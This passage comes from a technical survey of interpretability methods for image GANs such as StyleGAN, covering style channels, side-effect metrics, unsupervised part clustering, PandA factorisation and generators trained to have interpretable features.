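| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The scores in the last column are a poor measure of how much information each space contains. The styles are fixed functions of the code in Z, so S cannot contain anything about the face that Z lacks. Z scored 0.72 because the predictor had trouble extracting the information. Eastwood and colleagues also found that larger representations tend to score higher on informativeness, which may explain the small gap between W and S.

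Completeness also favours large spaces, because the base of its logarithm is the number of dimensions. An attribute that depended equally on ten numbers would score 0.63 in W, which has 512 dimensions, but 0.75 in S, which has 9,088. The raw scores therefore can't be compared directly to measure the advantage of S, but S still does better when the scores are converted back into counts. The average of 0.57 in W corresponds to about 15 equally important numbers per attribute, and the 0.87 in S to about three.

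Wu and colleagues tested W+ separately, on the less natural pictures that come from unrelated W vectors, where only 25 attributes were common enough to use. W+ scored 0.54 for disentanglement, 0.64 for completeness and 0.94 for informativeness. S did better on the same pictures, with 0.63, 0.81 and 0.98, but its disentanglement was 0.12 lower than in the first test, although the generator was the same. One can't conclude that W+ is more complete than W, which scored 0.57 in the first test, because the two tests use different pictures and attributes.

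All of these scores measure prediction, and a channel might predict lipstick just because it controls gender.

### Searching by region

The first search procedure looks for channels that affect one part of the picture. It uses gradient maps, which show how strongly each place in the picture responds to a tiny change in a channel.

1. Generate a picture and compute the gradient map of every channel, on a 32×32 grid to save time.
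2. Run a segmentation network on the picture and give each cell of the grid its most common label.
3. For each channel and region, keep the cells with the strongest gradients, as many as there are cells in the region.
4. Compute the overlap coefficient, $\mathrm{OC}_{u,c} = |G_u \cap M_c| \,/\, |M_c|^2$, where $G_u$ is the set of cells kept for channel $u$ and $M_c$ is the region.
5. Note which region has the highest coefficient, and repeat this for 1,000 pictures.
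6. Call the channel locally active if the same region wins in most of the pictures and at least twice as often as the runner-up.

The square in the denominator gives small regions more weight, since a close match with a small region is less likely to happen by accident. A perfect match scores 0.05 for a region of 20 cells and 0.01 for one of 100. In the last step, a channel counts as a hair channel if hair wins in 600 pictures and ears in 250, but not if ears win in 350.

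GAN Dissection compares a region with the places where a unit is active. A gradient map is better evidence of causation because it shows where the image changes when the channel changes. But it only describes very small changes, so one still has to make a full-sized edit and look at the result.

| Generator | Channels that scale feature maps | Locally active | Share | Most common regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
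| Faces, 1024 pixels | 6,048 | 1,871 | 30.9% | clothes (34.9%), hair (21%) |
| Bedrooms, 128 pixels | 5,376 | 421 | 7.8% | bed (27.6%) |
| Cars, 512×384 pixels | 5,952 | 913 | 15.3% | windows (33.1%), wheels (27.3%) |

Most of the locally active channels are in the middle layers. Faces may have the largest share because the training photographs are all aligned, so the mouth is always in about the same place, while a bed can be almost anywhere.

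Separate channels control whether the ear is visible, what shape it has and whether it has an earring. But a channel can be locally active without having an effect one could name. Wu and colleagues examined the most localised channels for nine regions of the face pictures and judged by eye which were meaningful. Across the nine regions, they accepted 37 of the 45 channels ranked in the top five for their region, 62 of the 90 in the top ten and 103 of the 180 in the top 20. The share falls from 82% to 57% and would probably keep falling further down the list, so not all of the 1,871 local channels are useful controls. For eyebrows, 19 of the top 20 channels were meaningful, compared with only six of the top 20 for eyes. Wu and colleagues call these counts subjective and note that they may include several channels with similar effects, such as changing the size of the lips.

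### Searching by example

The second procedure starts from a named attribute and 10 to 30 pictures that have it. Wu and colleagues express each style of an example picture as a distance from the average over all generated pictures, in standard deviations:

$$\delta^e = \frac{s^e - \mu^p}{\sigma^p}$$

For each channel $u$, they then take the mean $\mu^e_u$ and the standard deviation $\sigma^e_u$ of these distances over the examples, and rank the channels by

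$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu^e_u|}{\sigma^e_u}$$

Suppose that in three pictures of grey-haired people, one channel has distances of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another has 4, −1 and 3. Both average 2, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for the first and 2.65 for the second. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives scores of 20 and 0.75, so a channel scores highly only if it is unusual in the same way in all the examples. The method doesn't need pictures without the attribute. This helps with attributes like blond hair, where the counterexamples would have to cover every other hair colour. InterFaceGAN used 10,000 pictures with each attribute and 10,000 without.

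To check the ranking, Wu and colleagues used 1,000 examples per attribute and inspected the top 30 channels by hand. They found at least one controlling channel for 16 of 26 attributes, and for 14 of those 16, the top-ranked channel controlled the attribute. They then tried small sets of examples for sideburns, smiling and grey hair. With 20 examples, and considering only channels locally active in the right region, the top five included a verified channel more than 92% of the time.

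The figure of 16 is a little generous. It includes earrings, although the channel for earrings also affects gender. One channel is listed for both black and blond hair, and three are listed for both bangs and receding hairline. These channels seem to control how dark the hair is and how far it comes down the forehead, each of which the classifiers cover with two labels. Wu and colleagues also started with 40 attributes and removed those that were rare, ambiguous or neutral, which left 26.

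### Attributes that need several channels

The ranking found no single controlling channel for ten attributes: "young", "chubby", "high cheekbones", "big nose", "big lips", "bags under eyes", "brown hair", "straight hair", "arched eyebrows" and "bushy eyebrows". Wu and colleagues note that such attributes occur together with others in the training photographs, as high cheekbones do with smiling. The ranking missed channels for the two eyebrow attributes, though, since the search by region found one for each.

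"Young" is different because it combines several visible properties. Wrinkles, glasses and grey hair have separate channels, and making someone look younger may require changing all of them. Yan, Zhao and Shen (2023), in *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels*, rank channels by how strongly a classifier's output responds to them, averaged over 20 to 50 examples. They present a wrinkle channel as a control for "young" that StyleSpace analysis had missed. Wu and colleagues also found a wrinkle channel, so the disagreement is mostly about whether smoother skin is enough to count as youth. Yan and colleagues say that age also shows in the hair and eyebrows. Changing several of a layer's top channels together allowed them to make larger edits but sometimes failed, for example with grey hair. How strongly to change each channel relative to the others remains an open problem.

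Facial movements also seem to involve a few channels. Igaue, Correia-Caeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions*, adapted the ranking to monkeys. They measured each channel's distance from the animal's neutral face. To find channels for an open mouth, they took the average $\theta$ over expressions such as screams and yawns and subtracted the average over expressions such as blinks. The subtraction removes channels that respond to expressions in general. Changing the top five channels together opened the mouth, and changing another five closed the eyes. Each group's average value also separated the relevant expressions across 20 test animals.

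In *Generative Fields*, He, Henderson and Pugeault (2025) trained a network that adjusts all 4,928 feature-map channels of a smaller StyleGAN2 to give a generated face the pose and expression in a photograph. They made ten such edits to one face and listed the 50 channels that changed most in each. The ten lists contained only 94 different channels out of a possible 500. The edits therefore rely heavily on the same few channels, although small changes to the others may matter too.

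### Measuring side effects

Wu and colleagues introduced Attribute Dependency (AD) to measure how much an edit changes attributes that it should leave alone. It uses each classifier's logit, the raw score before conversion to a probability. (Probabilities level off near 0 and 1, so they hardly distinguish light lipstick from heavy lipstick.) If the edit targets attribute $t$, and $k$ other attributes have classifiers, then

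$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \neq t} \frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)}\right], \qquad \text{max-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \neq t} \frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

where $\Delta l_i$ is the change in the logit for attribute $i$, $\sigma(l_i)$ is the standard deviation of that logit over many generated pictures, and the average runs over the edited pictures. Suppose that adding lipstick shifts three other attributes by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. The mean is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.2, and the maximum is 0.3.

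Both the mean and the maximum change in the other attributes are worth reporting. If an edit shifts one of 30 other attributes by 1.5 and leaves the rest unchanged, the mean change is only 0.05, but the maximum is 1.5.

A weak edit has few side effects, so a fair comparison requires edits of equal strength. For each picture, Wu and colleagues searched for the step size that changes the target attribute's logit by a fixed amount, up to one standard deviation. They also made control pictures with the same latent code and different random noise, to measure how much the logits vary when nothing important has changed. On 3,000 faces, single style channels had lower mean and maximum side effects than GANSpace and InterFaceGAN directions for gender, grey hair and lipstick. The comparison covers only attributes that all three methods could edit, which excludes "young" and "chubby".

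Yan and colleagues propose dividing the change in the target by the average change in the other attributes, to make edits of different strengths comparable. This doesn't seem to solve the problem completely. StyleSpace and Yan and colleagues' paper list the same top channel for smiling, yet the latter reports a ratio of 2.46 for StyleSpace and 8.42 for its own single channel. Either Yan and colleagues used a different channel when they reproduced StyleSpace, or the ratio still depends on the strength of the edit.

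AD also depends entirely on the classifiers. If no classifier exists for ear shape or the background, an edit can change them without affecting the score. The classifiers are also biased. Wu and colleagues show that the lipstick classifier may miss lipstick on a man and the grey-hair classifier may miss grey hair on a woman. An edit that changes only gender could therefore shift the lipstick logit, and AD would count this as a side effect. Classifiers are also unreliable on unrealistic pictures. He and colleagues saw a similar problem with a pose detector, which scored edits in the fine layers better than edits in the middle layers, although the faces had torn areas.

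Wang and colleagues therefore added a measure called region purity, the share of the squared pixel change that falls inside the target region. They used it to test control units, each of which is a small group of channels that act on one region, together with an adjustment to the previous layer that makes the channels' feature maps fill that region. They developed control units because single channels often changed too little, producing, for example, an incomplete goatee. The table compares control units with two other kinds of edit.

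| Attribute | Measure | InterFaceGAN direction in W | Top StyleSpace channel | Control unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Success rate | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Bangs | Region purity | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Bangs | Mean-AD | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Bushy eyebrows | Success rate | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Bushy eyebrows | Region purity | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Bushy eyebrows | Mean-AD | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
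| Black hair | Success rate | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Black hair | Region purity | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Black hair | Mean-AD | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The eyebrow channel has a mean-AD of only 0.11, but 69% of the pixel change is outside the eyebrows, because eyebrows are small and even a faint change to the rest of the picture adds up. The success rate is the share of faces on which an edit could change the target enough while keeping the picture realistic. For black hair, the single channel had a success rate of 58%. The channel is more specific than the direction in W, but it often fails to produce the whole attribute.

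### Choosing a varied set of channels

Anyone who explores a generator without a particular attribute in mind will meet many near-duplicates, since hundreds of channels affect the hair alone. Simsar, Kocasari and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them*, select a short and varied list. They raise and lower each channel by a fixed amount in 128 pictures, record where the picture changes, and cluster channels with similar changes. Then they build up the set of selected channels $P$ one at a time, always adding the channel that most increases

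$$F(P) = \sum_{i \in V,\, j \in P} \mathrm{sim}(i, j) + \lambda \sum_k \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \in C_k \cap P} r_i\Big)$$

$V$ is the set of all candidate channels, $C_k$ is a cluster, and $r_i$ measures how visibly channel $i$ changes the picture. The first sum favours channels that resemble many others. The logarithm in the second sum makes a second channel from the same cluster worth less than the first. Say one cluster has channels with $r$ values of 5 and 4, and another has a channel with 3. Once the channel with 5 is in the set, adding the one with 4 raises the second sum by $\log 10 - \log 6 = 0.51$, while adding the one with 3 raises it by $\log 4 = 1.39$. Without the second sum, the top 25 channels for faces covered only two regions.

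In a study with 25 participants, the selected channels scored 4.32 out of 5 for disentanglement, compared with 2.91 for SeFa and 2.46 for GANSpace. Simsar and colleagues attribute this to working in S, so the result supports using style channels more than it supports their selection method. The comparison with StyleSpace analysis is a better test of the selection method. Participants rated the variety of its three hair channels at 4.35, against 2.68 for the three that StyleSpace analysis ranked highest. This difference is partly by design, since the method picked its three channels from different clusters. The method needs no attribute labels, but a person still has to name what each channel does. It also doesn't look for combinations of channels.

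Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) reassess both methods in *GeoNaviDiff* before using style channels to steer a diffusion model. They credit StyleSpace analysis with showing that "selected coordinates" give localised controls, and say its advantage in disentanglement and completeness holds "under its evaluation protocols". They treat S as a source of candidate channels, which number in the thousands and often have redundant effects. To choose among them, they use Simsar and colleagues' clusters and have a vision-language model examine each cluster's effect and discard the clusters without a clear meaning. A person can do this filtering instead, as Wu and colleagues did in 2020.

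## Splitting feature maps into parts without labels

A mouth or a pillow usually depends on many feature maps at once, which is one reason a single style channel often changes only part of it. Another approach is to take the values of all the units at one cell of the grid, which form that cell's feature vector. If the cells that draw eyes have similar vectors in every picture, and these differ from the vectors of cells that draw hair, an algorithm can sort the cells into parts without a segmentation network, and a person only has to name the groups afterwards.

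### Clustering the cells

In *Editing in Style*, Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020) split feature maps into parts without labels using spherical k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors by direction, regardless of length.

1. Generate 200 pictures and keep one layer's feature maps, rescaled so that each unit has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Pool the feature vectors of all cells in all pictures. A layer with a 32×32 grid gives 204,800 vectors. The algorithm receives no information about the picture or position that a vector came from.
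3. Choose a number of clusters and run the algorithm. It assigns each vector to the most similar cluster centre, recomputes the centres, and repeats.
4. Colour the cells of five to ten pictures by cluster, name the clusters, and merge those that cover the same part.

Collins and colleagues tried several layers and numbers of clusters and kept the combination that looked most meaningful. For StyleGAN, they chose the first layer with a 32×32 grid. The clusters matched the eyes, nose and mouth in faces, and beds, pillows and windows in bedrooms. The bedrooms are stronger evidence because a pillow can be almost anywhere in the image, unlike the mouth in an aligned portrait.

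The clusters also show which style channels to change in order to copy a part from one picture to another. For channel $c$ and cluster $k$, Collins and colleagues compute

$$M_{k,c} = \frac{1}{NHW} \sum_{n,h,w} r_{n,c,h,w}^2 \, u_{n,k,h,w}$$

where $r$ is the channel's value at a cell, $u$ is 1 if the cell belongs to the cluster and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over $N$ pictures with $H \times W$ cells each. Since every channel has a variance of 1, its values of $M$ add up to 1 over all clusters. $M_{k,c}$ is therefore the share of the channel's activity that falls on the part. This share tends to be low for small parts. If the eyes cover 2% of the cells, a channel needs five times its average squared activity there to reach a share of 0.1.

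To copy the part, one moves the styles $\sigma$ of the target picture towards those of the reference picture:

$$\sigma_c^{\text{new}} = \sigma_c^{\text{target}} + q_c\,(\sigma_c^{\text{reference}} - \sigma_c^{\text{target}})$$

Setting every $q_c$ to 1 would copy everything this layer controls. Collins and colleagues instead sort the channels by $M_{k,c}$ and set $q_c = 1$ for as many of the top channels as they can while keeping the sum of $1 - M_{k,c}$ over those channels within a limit. If the shares are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and the limit is 0.5, the first two channels add up to 0.3, and the third would raise the sum to 0.7, so it can't be copied in full. Channels with a share below 0.1 stay unchanged whatever the limit.

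Across 50,000 edited faces, changes to the eyes and mouth stayed local, but changing the nose also slightly altered the rest of the face. In bedrooms, replacing the bed sometimes changed a picture on the wall. The method can transfer a bed between rooms seen from different angles, though the copy is not always faithful, and some windows looked little like the reference. Editing raised the FID from 4.4 to 5.4 for faces and from 2.8 to 4.5 for bedrooms. Pasting feature values directly from one face into another also gave an FID of 5.4, despite visible faults such as misaligned noses, so the score is evidently too coarse to compare local edits.

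### How simply the features encode parts

K-means finds a part only if its feature vectors form a compact group. To see how the vectors are actually arranged, one needs labels. Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, enlarged the feature maps of every layer to the size of the picture and stacked them, so that each pixel has one long vector $r$. They then learned a matrix $T$ that turns this vector into one score per class:

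$$s = T r$$

Each class's score is a fixed weighted sum of units, with no further processing, and the class with the highest score is the label. Xu and Zheng used labels from a segmentation network for training and tested the result on 10,000 new pictures. They also trained two nonlinear readouts for comparison. The table gives the mean IoU in percent for StyleGAN2, by the number of labelled pictures used in training.

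| Pictures of | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 51,200 | 51,200, best nonlinear readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 55.6 | 64.8 | 68.4 | 70.2 | 79.7 | 81.0 |
| Bedrooms | 21.5 | 36.5 | 38.6 | 42.2 | 53.9 | 55.8 |
| Churches | 19.7 | 24.2 | 26.3 | 27.7 | 37.7 | 38.7 |

The nonlinear readouts scored only slightly higher. The largest gap was for the original StyleGAN's bedrooms, 39.9 against 43.3. These scores measure agreement with the segmentation network, so the low scores for churches may be partly due to that network's mistakes.

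A part therefore seems to correspond to a fixed combination of units. This is more orderly than information scattered over the whole layer, but less convenient than a single "nose unit". Like IoU, though, the readout is not evidence that the units cause the part to appear.

Xu and Zheng also searched for latent codes whose readout matched a given layout of parts, then scored how well the new pictures followed that layout. Searches using a readout trained on eight pictures scored 39.4 for faces and 21.7 for bedrooms, compared with 34.3 and 17.3 for searches guided by the full segmentation network. For churches, the network did better, with 23.1 against 19.6. The readout is good enough to steer the generator, but the search changes the whole latent code, so these results don't show that the units with large weights produce the part.

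The linear readout helps explain why k-means often splits hair into several clusters and misses the lips. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning*, averaged the feature vectors of each class and assigned every pixel to the nearest average. This scored 49.6 on StyleGAN2 faces, compared with 82.7 for a linear readout. The classes are easy to separate but not compact. If a long, thin group of points has a small, round group beside one end, a straight line can separate the two, but k-means assigns the points at that end of the long group to the small group because they are closer to its centre.

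Their algorithm, KLiSH, looks for groups that a linear classifier can separate:

1. Run k-means with many clusters, for example 100, so that few of them straddle two parts.
2. Train a linear classifier for each cluster to separate it from all the others, drop the clusters that it separates worst, and run k-means again from the remaining centres.
3. Retrain the classifiers, find the cluster with the lowest IoU between the classifier's output and the cluster itself, and merge it with the cluster it is most easily confused with.
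4. Repeat step 3 until the number of clusters looks right.

After matching the clusters to named parts, Xu and colleagues measured a mean IoU of 56.3 for StyleGAN2 faces with 26 clusters, compared with 52.6 for k-means. The gain was larger for Progressive GAN, where the mean IoU was 29.0, compared with 17.4 for k-means. These scores are the best of five runs and are far below those of the linear readout, which uses labels.

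In a test by Xu and colleagues, KLiSH saved about one picture's worth of labelling. They trained a segmentation network on generated faces with KLiSH's labels, and it scored 47.2 on real photographs. When the labels came from a linear readout instead, the network scored 47.1 with a readout trained on one labelled picture and 58.5 with ten. The network trained on KLiSH's labels also found no hats or earrings. Someone who can spend a few hours outlining parts in ten pictures will probably get better results that way than with clustering.

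*DatasetGAN* (Zhang, Ling and colleagues, 2021) took the labelling approach much further. One annotator outlined parts in 16 to 40 generated pictures per category, spending about 19 minutes on each face. Ten small three-layer networks then classified each pixel by majority vote, using its vector of 5,056 numbers. Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 labelled pictures, dropped the 10% on which the ten networks disagreed most, and trained an ordinary segmentation network on the rest. The table compares that network's mean IoU on 20 real photographs per category with that of a semi-supervised method that had the same annotated pictures and many unlabelled photographs.

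| Category | Annotated pictures | Classes | DatasetGAN | Semi-supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 16 | 34 | 53.5 | 48.2 |
| Cars | 16 | 20 | 62.3 | 44.5 |
| Birds | 30 | 11 | 36.8 | 25.0 |
| Cats | 30 | 16 | 31.3 | 24.9 |
| Bedrooms | 40 | 19 | 36.8 | 30.2 |

*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, describes DatasetGAN as comparable to fully supervised methods. That description is fair for car parts. With 25 annotated pictures, DatasetGAN scored 57.7 on one set of photographs and 55.7 on another, while a network trained on 2,600 annotated photographs scored 59.4 and 54.3. The description is less fair for locating points on birds, such as the tip of the beak, where DatasetGAN placed 32% of the points correctly at the strictest tolerance, compared with 54% for full supervision.

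Most errors involved thin parts, such as whiskers and wrinkles, or parts without a clear edge, such as a cat's neck. Bird legs failed instead because the generator drew them so faintly that the annotator could hardly outline them. Since a missing part can result from the generator rather than the method, it makes sense to look at the generated images first.

### Separating where from what

Clustering puts each cell into one group, but it does not describe the different looks that a part can have. Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2022), in *PandA*, learn parts and appearances together, and use no labels for either. Write the feature maps of picture $i$ as a matrix $R_i$ with one row per unit and one column per cell. PandA approximates it as

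$$R_i \approx A \Lambda_i P^T$$

Each column of $P$ is a part factor, whose entries give how strongly the part covers each cell. Each column of $A$ is an appearance factor, with one number per unit. All pictures share $A$ and $P$, but each has its own coefficients $\Lambda_i$. Each entry of $\Lambda_i$ gives the amount of one appearance at one part in picture $i$.

If the columns of $A$ and of $P$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the best coefficients are $\Lambda_i = A^T R_i P$. Substituting this gives the objective

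$$\min_{A,P} \sum_i \lVert R_i - A(A^T R_i P)P^T \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad P \ge 0$$

A good reconstruction pushes the columns close to right angles without a separate rule. If two part factors in $P$ are at right angles, their dot product is zero, and since neither contains negative numbers, every term of that product must be zero. So no cell can belong to both parts. When Oldfield and colleagues allowed negative numbers, each factor spread over the whole picture.

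Optimising $A$ and $P$ together is difficult, so the algorithm alternates between them:

1. Start $A$ with the principal directions of the feature vectors, which describe the most common appearances, and $P$ with small random positive numbers.
2. Hold $A$ fixed, move $P$ a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and set any negative entries to zero.
3. Hold the new $P$ fixed and move $A$ a small step in the same way.
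4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

To edit a picture, one adds appearance $a_j$ at part $p_k$ and runs the later layers $f$ as usual:

$$x' = f(R_i + \alpha\, a_j p_k^T)$$

Suppose a layer has two units and three cells, the appearance is $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, the part is $p = (0, 0.8, 0.6)$ and the strength is $\alpha = 5$. The first unit rises by 0, 2.4 and 1.8 in the three cells, and the second by 0, 3.2 and 2.4. The first cell doesn't change because the part doesn't cover it. A user can also redraw $p$ by hand. Oldfield and colleagues enlarged one eye without changing the other by keeping only half of the "eyes" part.

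Using more part factors produces smaller parts, from regions as large as the whole face down to eyebrows and teeth. $P$ assigns the same cells to each part in every picture, so it suits aligned pictures. For cars or animals, an optional step adjusts $P$ to the individual picture in about an eighth of a second.

Oldfield and colleagues found an appearance factor for "background" in all five generators they tried (Progressive GAN, BigGAN and three versions of StyleGAN). Adding it on top of an object replaces the object with surroundings that fit the picture. The algorithm starts from the most common appearances, and background fills much of most pictures, so it may be less surprising than they suggest that such different designs share this factor. The factor locates the background decently but not precisely. Its masks had a mean IoU of 0.65 for dogs and 0.46 for faces, measured against the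 output of another network.

### How local the edits are

Oldfield and colleagues measure locality by dividing the change outside the target region by the change inside it:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\lVert (1-m) * (x_i - x_i') \rVert}{\lVert m * (x_i - x_i') \rVert}$$

Here $m$ is a mask of the region, $*$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and lower is better. They edited 10,000 faces with each method.

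| Method | Eyes | Nose | Open mouth | Smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeFa | 5.01 | 6.89 | 3.45 | 5.04 |
| GANSpace | 2.80 | 4.89 | 3.25 | 2.44 |
| StyleSpace | 1.26 | 1.70 | 1.24 | 2.06 |
| PandA | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

PandA has the lowest ratio for all four edits, but all four ratios are above 1, so on average the total change outside the eyes was slightly larger than the change to the eyes. The edit adds nothing to the other cells of the feature maps, so the later layers must spread the change.

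A ratio of 1.04 is better than it sounds, because the eyes are small. If they covered 5% of the picture, the average squared change per pixel would still be about 18 times greater inside the region than outside it. On six further edits, such as darker eyebrows and a sideways glance, PandA scored between 0.41 and 0.80, and StyleSpace between 1.50 and 2.52. The ratio doesn't measure whether an edit had the intended effect, so a smudge confined to the eyes would also score well.

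PandA is also much faster. It took 0.87 minutes to train on one GPU for these comparisons, compared with 177 minutes for StyleSpace, which has to compute gradient maps for thousands of channels. Neither figure seems to include the time a person needs to look through the factors or channels and name them.

Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that strict locality has a drawback. Removing a tree leaves its shadow on the ground, because the generator has no information linking the shadow to the tree. They also find that editing feature maps causes artefacts more often than editing latent codes, probably because it can put a layer into states that no latent code produces. Some change outside the region can be desirable for realism, so a method with a higher ratio may be the better choice.

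### Accounting for every patch

PandA's factors approximate the feature maps, and an interpreter usually looks at only a few of them. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Primitive Representation Structures for Image Generation*, which they revised in September 2025, aim for a complete account. They divide a picture into patches and split a layer's features $r$ into components, each responsible for a particular set of patches. They state three axioms that the components should satisfy:

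- Completeness: the components add up to the features, $r = r_0 + \sum_k \Delta r_k$, where $r_0$ is the average over all latent codes.
- Spatial boundedness: a component changes only its own patches.
- Consistency: a component adds the same pattern to the picture whichever other components are present.

The last two are hard to satisfy because, together with completeness, they require the later layers to behave additively, so that the picture is a sum of patterns, even though those layers are nonlinear.

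To find the components, Chen and colleagues first compute a minimal feature for every set of patches $S$. This is the smallest change from $r_0$ with which the generator still reproduces those patches:

$$\hat{r}_S = \arg\min_{r'} \lVert r' - r_0 \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that } f(r') \text{ matches the picture on } S$$

In practice, they let each number in $r'$ vary only between its value in $r_0$ and its value in $r$, and search by gradient descent. They then define the component for a set of patches $B$ as

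$$\Delta r_B = -\sum_{S' \subseteq B} (-1)^{|B|-|S'|}\, \hat{r}_{N \setminus S'}$$

where $N$ is the set of all patches. They call this an OR interaction, because the generator needs the component if it has to draw any one of the patches in $B$.

To illustrate the formula, suppose there are two patches and each feature is a single number. Let the minimal change $v$ be 0 for no patches, 5 for patch 1, 4 for patch 2 and 7 for both.

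- Once patch 2 is there, adding patch 1 costs 7 − 4 = 3, so the component for patch 1 alone is 3.
- Once patch 1 is there, adding patch 2 costs 7 − 5 = 2, so the component for patch 2 alone is 2.
- Drawing the patches separately would cost 5 + 4 = 9, but drawing both costs 7. The difference of 2 is the shared component.

Patch 1 needs its own component and the shared one, which add up to 3 + 2 = 5. Patch 2 needs 2 + 2 = 4. Together the patches need 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, and all three sums are exact.

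The sums would be exact for any other numbers too. If the value for both patches together were 12 instead of 7, the components would be 8, 7 and −3, and the sums 8 − 3 = 5, 7 − 3 = 4 and 8 + 7 − 3 = 12 would still be right. There are three components and three values to match, so a solution always exists, and the same holds for more patches. Chen and colleagues prove this in general, but their proof applies to any table of values, so it isn't evidence about the generator. That evidence has to come from whether the components are sparse, local and consistent, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

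Chen and colleagues tested this on a variational autoencoder, a one-step diffusion model, BigGAN and a StyleGAN that generates cats. They cut each picture into a 6×6 grid but used only nine random patches on the main object, because the number of components doubles with every patch, from $2^9 = 512$ for nine patches to about 69 billion for all 36. The components therefore add up to the minimal feature for those nine patches, which may leave out much of what the layer contains about the rest of the picture.

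The components were sparse, with most of their numbers close to zero. Some of this sparsity comes from the method, since a minimal feature leaves as much as possible at the baseline. But replacing StyleGAN's features with random numbers made the components much denser, so the trained features must contribute as well.

They also tried to rebuild the minimal features from only the 30 largest of the 512 components, and report an error of 0.3 to 0.5%. This figure is hard to interpret because it divides the average error of a single number by the length (norm) of the entire vector. For example, a vector of 10,000 numbers with a typical size of 1 has a length of 100, so an average error of 0.4 comes to 0.4% by this measure, even though the numbers are off by 40% of their typical size on average. The actual errors may be much smaller, but we can't tell from the percentage.

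The evidence for locality is better. In every pattern measured, more than 97.9% of the magnitude lay within the component's own patches. Magnitudes combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, however, so the change outside those patches could still have 20% of the total magnitude. Adding all the components that should not affect a chosen patch left that patch almost unchanged while the others took shape.

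To test consistency, they first drew different sets of other patches and then added a component, whose pattern looked much the same each time. They fault GAN Dissection for lacking this consistency. Its door units are a clear example, since they work on buildings but not in the sky. However, the consistency test varies the surroundings only within one picture, whose patches already fit together. It doesn't show what a component would do in a different scene, which is where the door units failed.

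A further test compared pictures of the same kind of object. For the autoencoder, 88.0% of the 20 largest components in one picture covered a set of patches that was also among the 100 largest in another. For the diffusion model, the figure was 76.3%. Picking 100 of 512 at random would give about 20%. The overlap shows that similar sets of positions matter in both pictures, but not that those positions contain the same thing. Chen and colleagues report no figure for the two GANs.

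Even a perfect result would leave the components without names, because the patches are grid squares, and one square can contain half an eye and some cheek. Chen and colleagues plan to segment pictures into more natural patches automatically. Clusters of cells like those in *Editing in Style* might be a reasonable starting point, since many follow the outlines of parts.

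## Training generators whose features are interpretable

All the methods so far search a finished generator for components that correspond to concepts. The alternative is to train a generator so that chosen components correspond to concepts from the start. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which proposed one such design for classifiers, argues for this approach because a simple classifier trained on a finished network's activations may predict a concept well without showing how to change the activations to alter only that concept.

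Building concepts into a generator requires a different loss, a different architecture or labelled pictures, and sometimes all three. It can also make the generated pictures worse, because the generator has to meet a second requirement besides fooling the discriminator.

### Codes that a network can read back from the picture

InfoGAN, which Chen, Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, needs no labels and mainly changes the loss. Its generator receives the usual random noise $z$ and a short extra code $c$, such as one of ten categories or a number between −1 and 1. A second network, $Q$, looks at the finished picture and estimates $c$. The generator and $Q$ both train to minimise an extra term:

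$$-\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z,c}\big[\log Q(c \mid G(z,c))\big]$$

This term is small only if $c$ changes the picture in a way that $Q$ can recognise, so the generator has to use the code. Voynov and Babenko later used a reconstructor to apply the same principle to already trained generators.

The loss doesn't determine which property the code will control. Nguyen-Phuoc, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *HoloGAN* that a code may end up with no meaning to humans, and later theory confirmed this problem for unlabelled methods in general. They also found InfoGAN very sensitive to the number and distribution of the codes, and could not get its official implementation to train on pictures of cars.

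### One region per unit

In *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Networks*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2022) wanted each unit in one layer to draw the same region, such as the eyes or the mouth, in every picture. Their method, which needs no part labels, adds a new loss to a trained generator at a layer with a 32×32 grid and continues training.

1. Divide the layer's units into up to 24 groups whose feature maps are active in similar places. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a set of overlapping clusters, does the sorting.
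2. Compare each unit's feature map $r_j$ with the average map $\bar{r}_c$ of every group, using $g = \sum_{j,c} W_{jc} \cdot (r_j \odot \bar{r}_c)$. Each $W_{jc}$ is a learned list with one weight per cell.
3. Push the weights up where unit $j$ belongs to group $c$, and down where it doesn't.
4. Train the generator to raise $g$ while it continues to play against the discriminator.

If $q_j$ is the group of unit $j$ and $k$ runs over the cells, step 3 minimises

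$$L_{\text{interp}} = -\sum_{j,k} W_{j q_j k} + \lambda_1 \sum_{j,k} \sum_{c \neq q_j} W_{jck}$$

with $\lambda_1 = 2/3$. The complete loss is

$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_0 \big( L_{\text{group}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{real}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{interp}} \big)$$

where $L_{\text{group}}$ measures how well the units fit their groups, and the choice of groups maximises it. $L_{\text{real}}$ is the negative log-probability of the feature maps under a model in which a higher $g$ makes them more probable.

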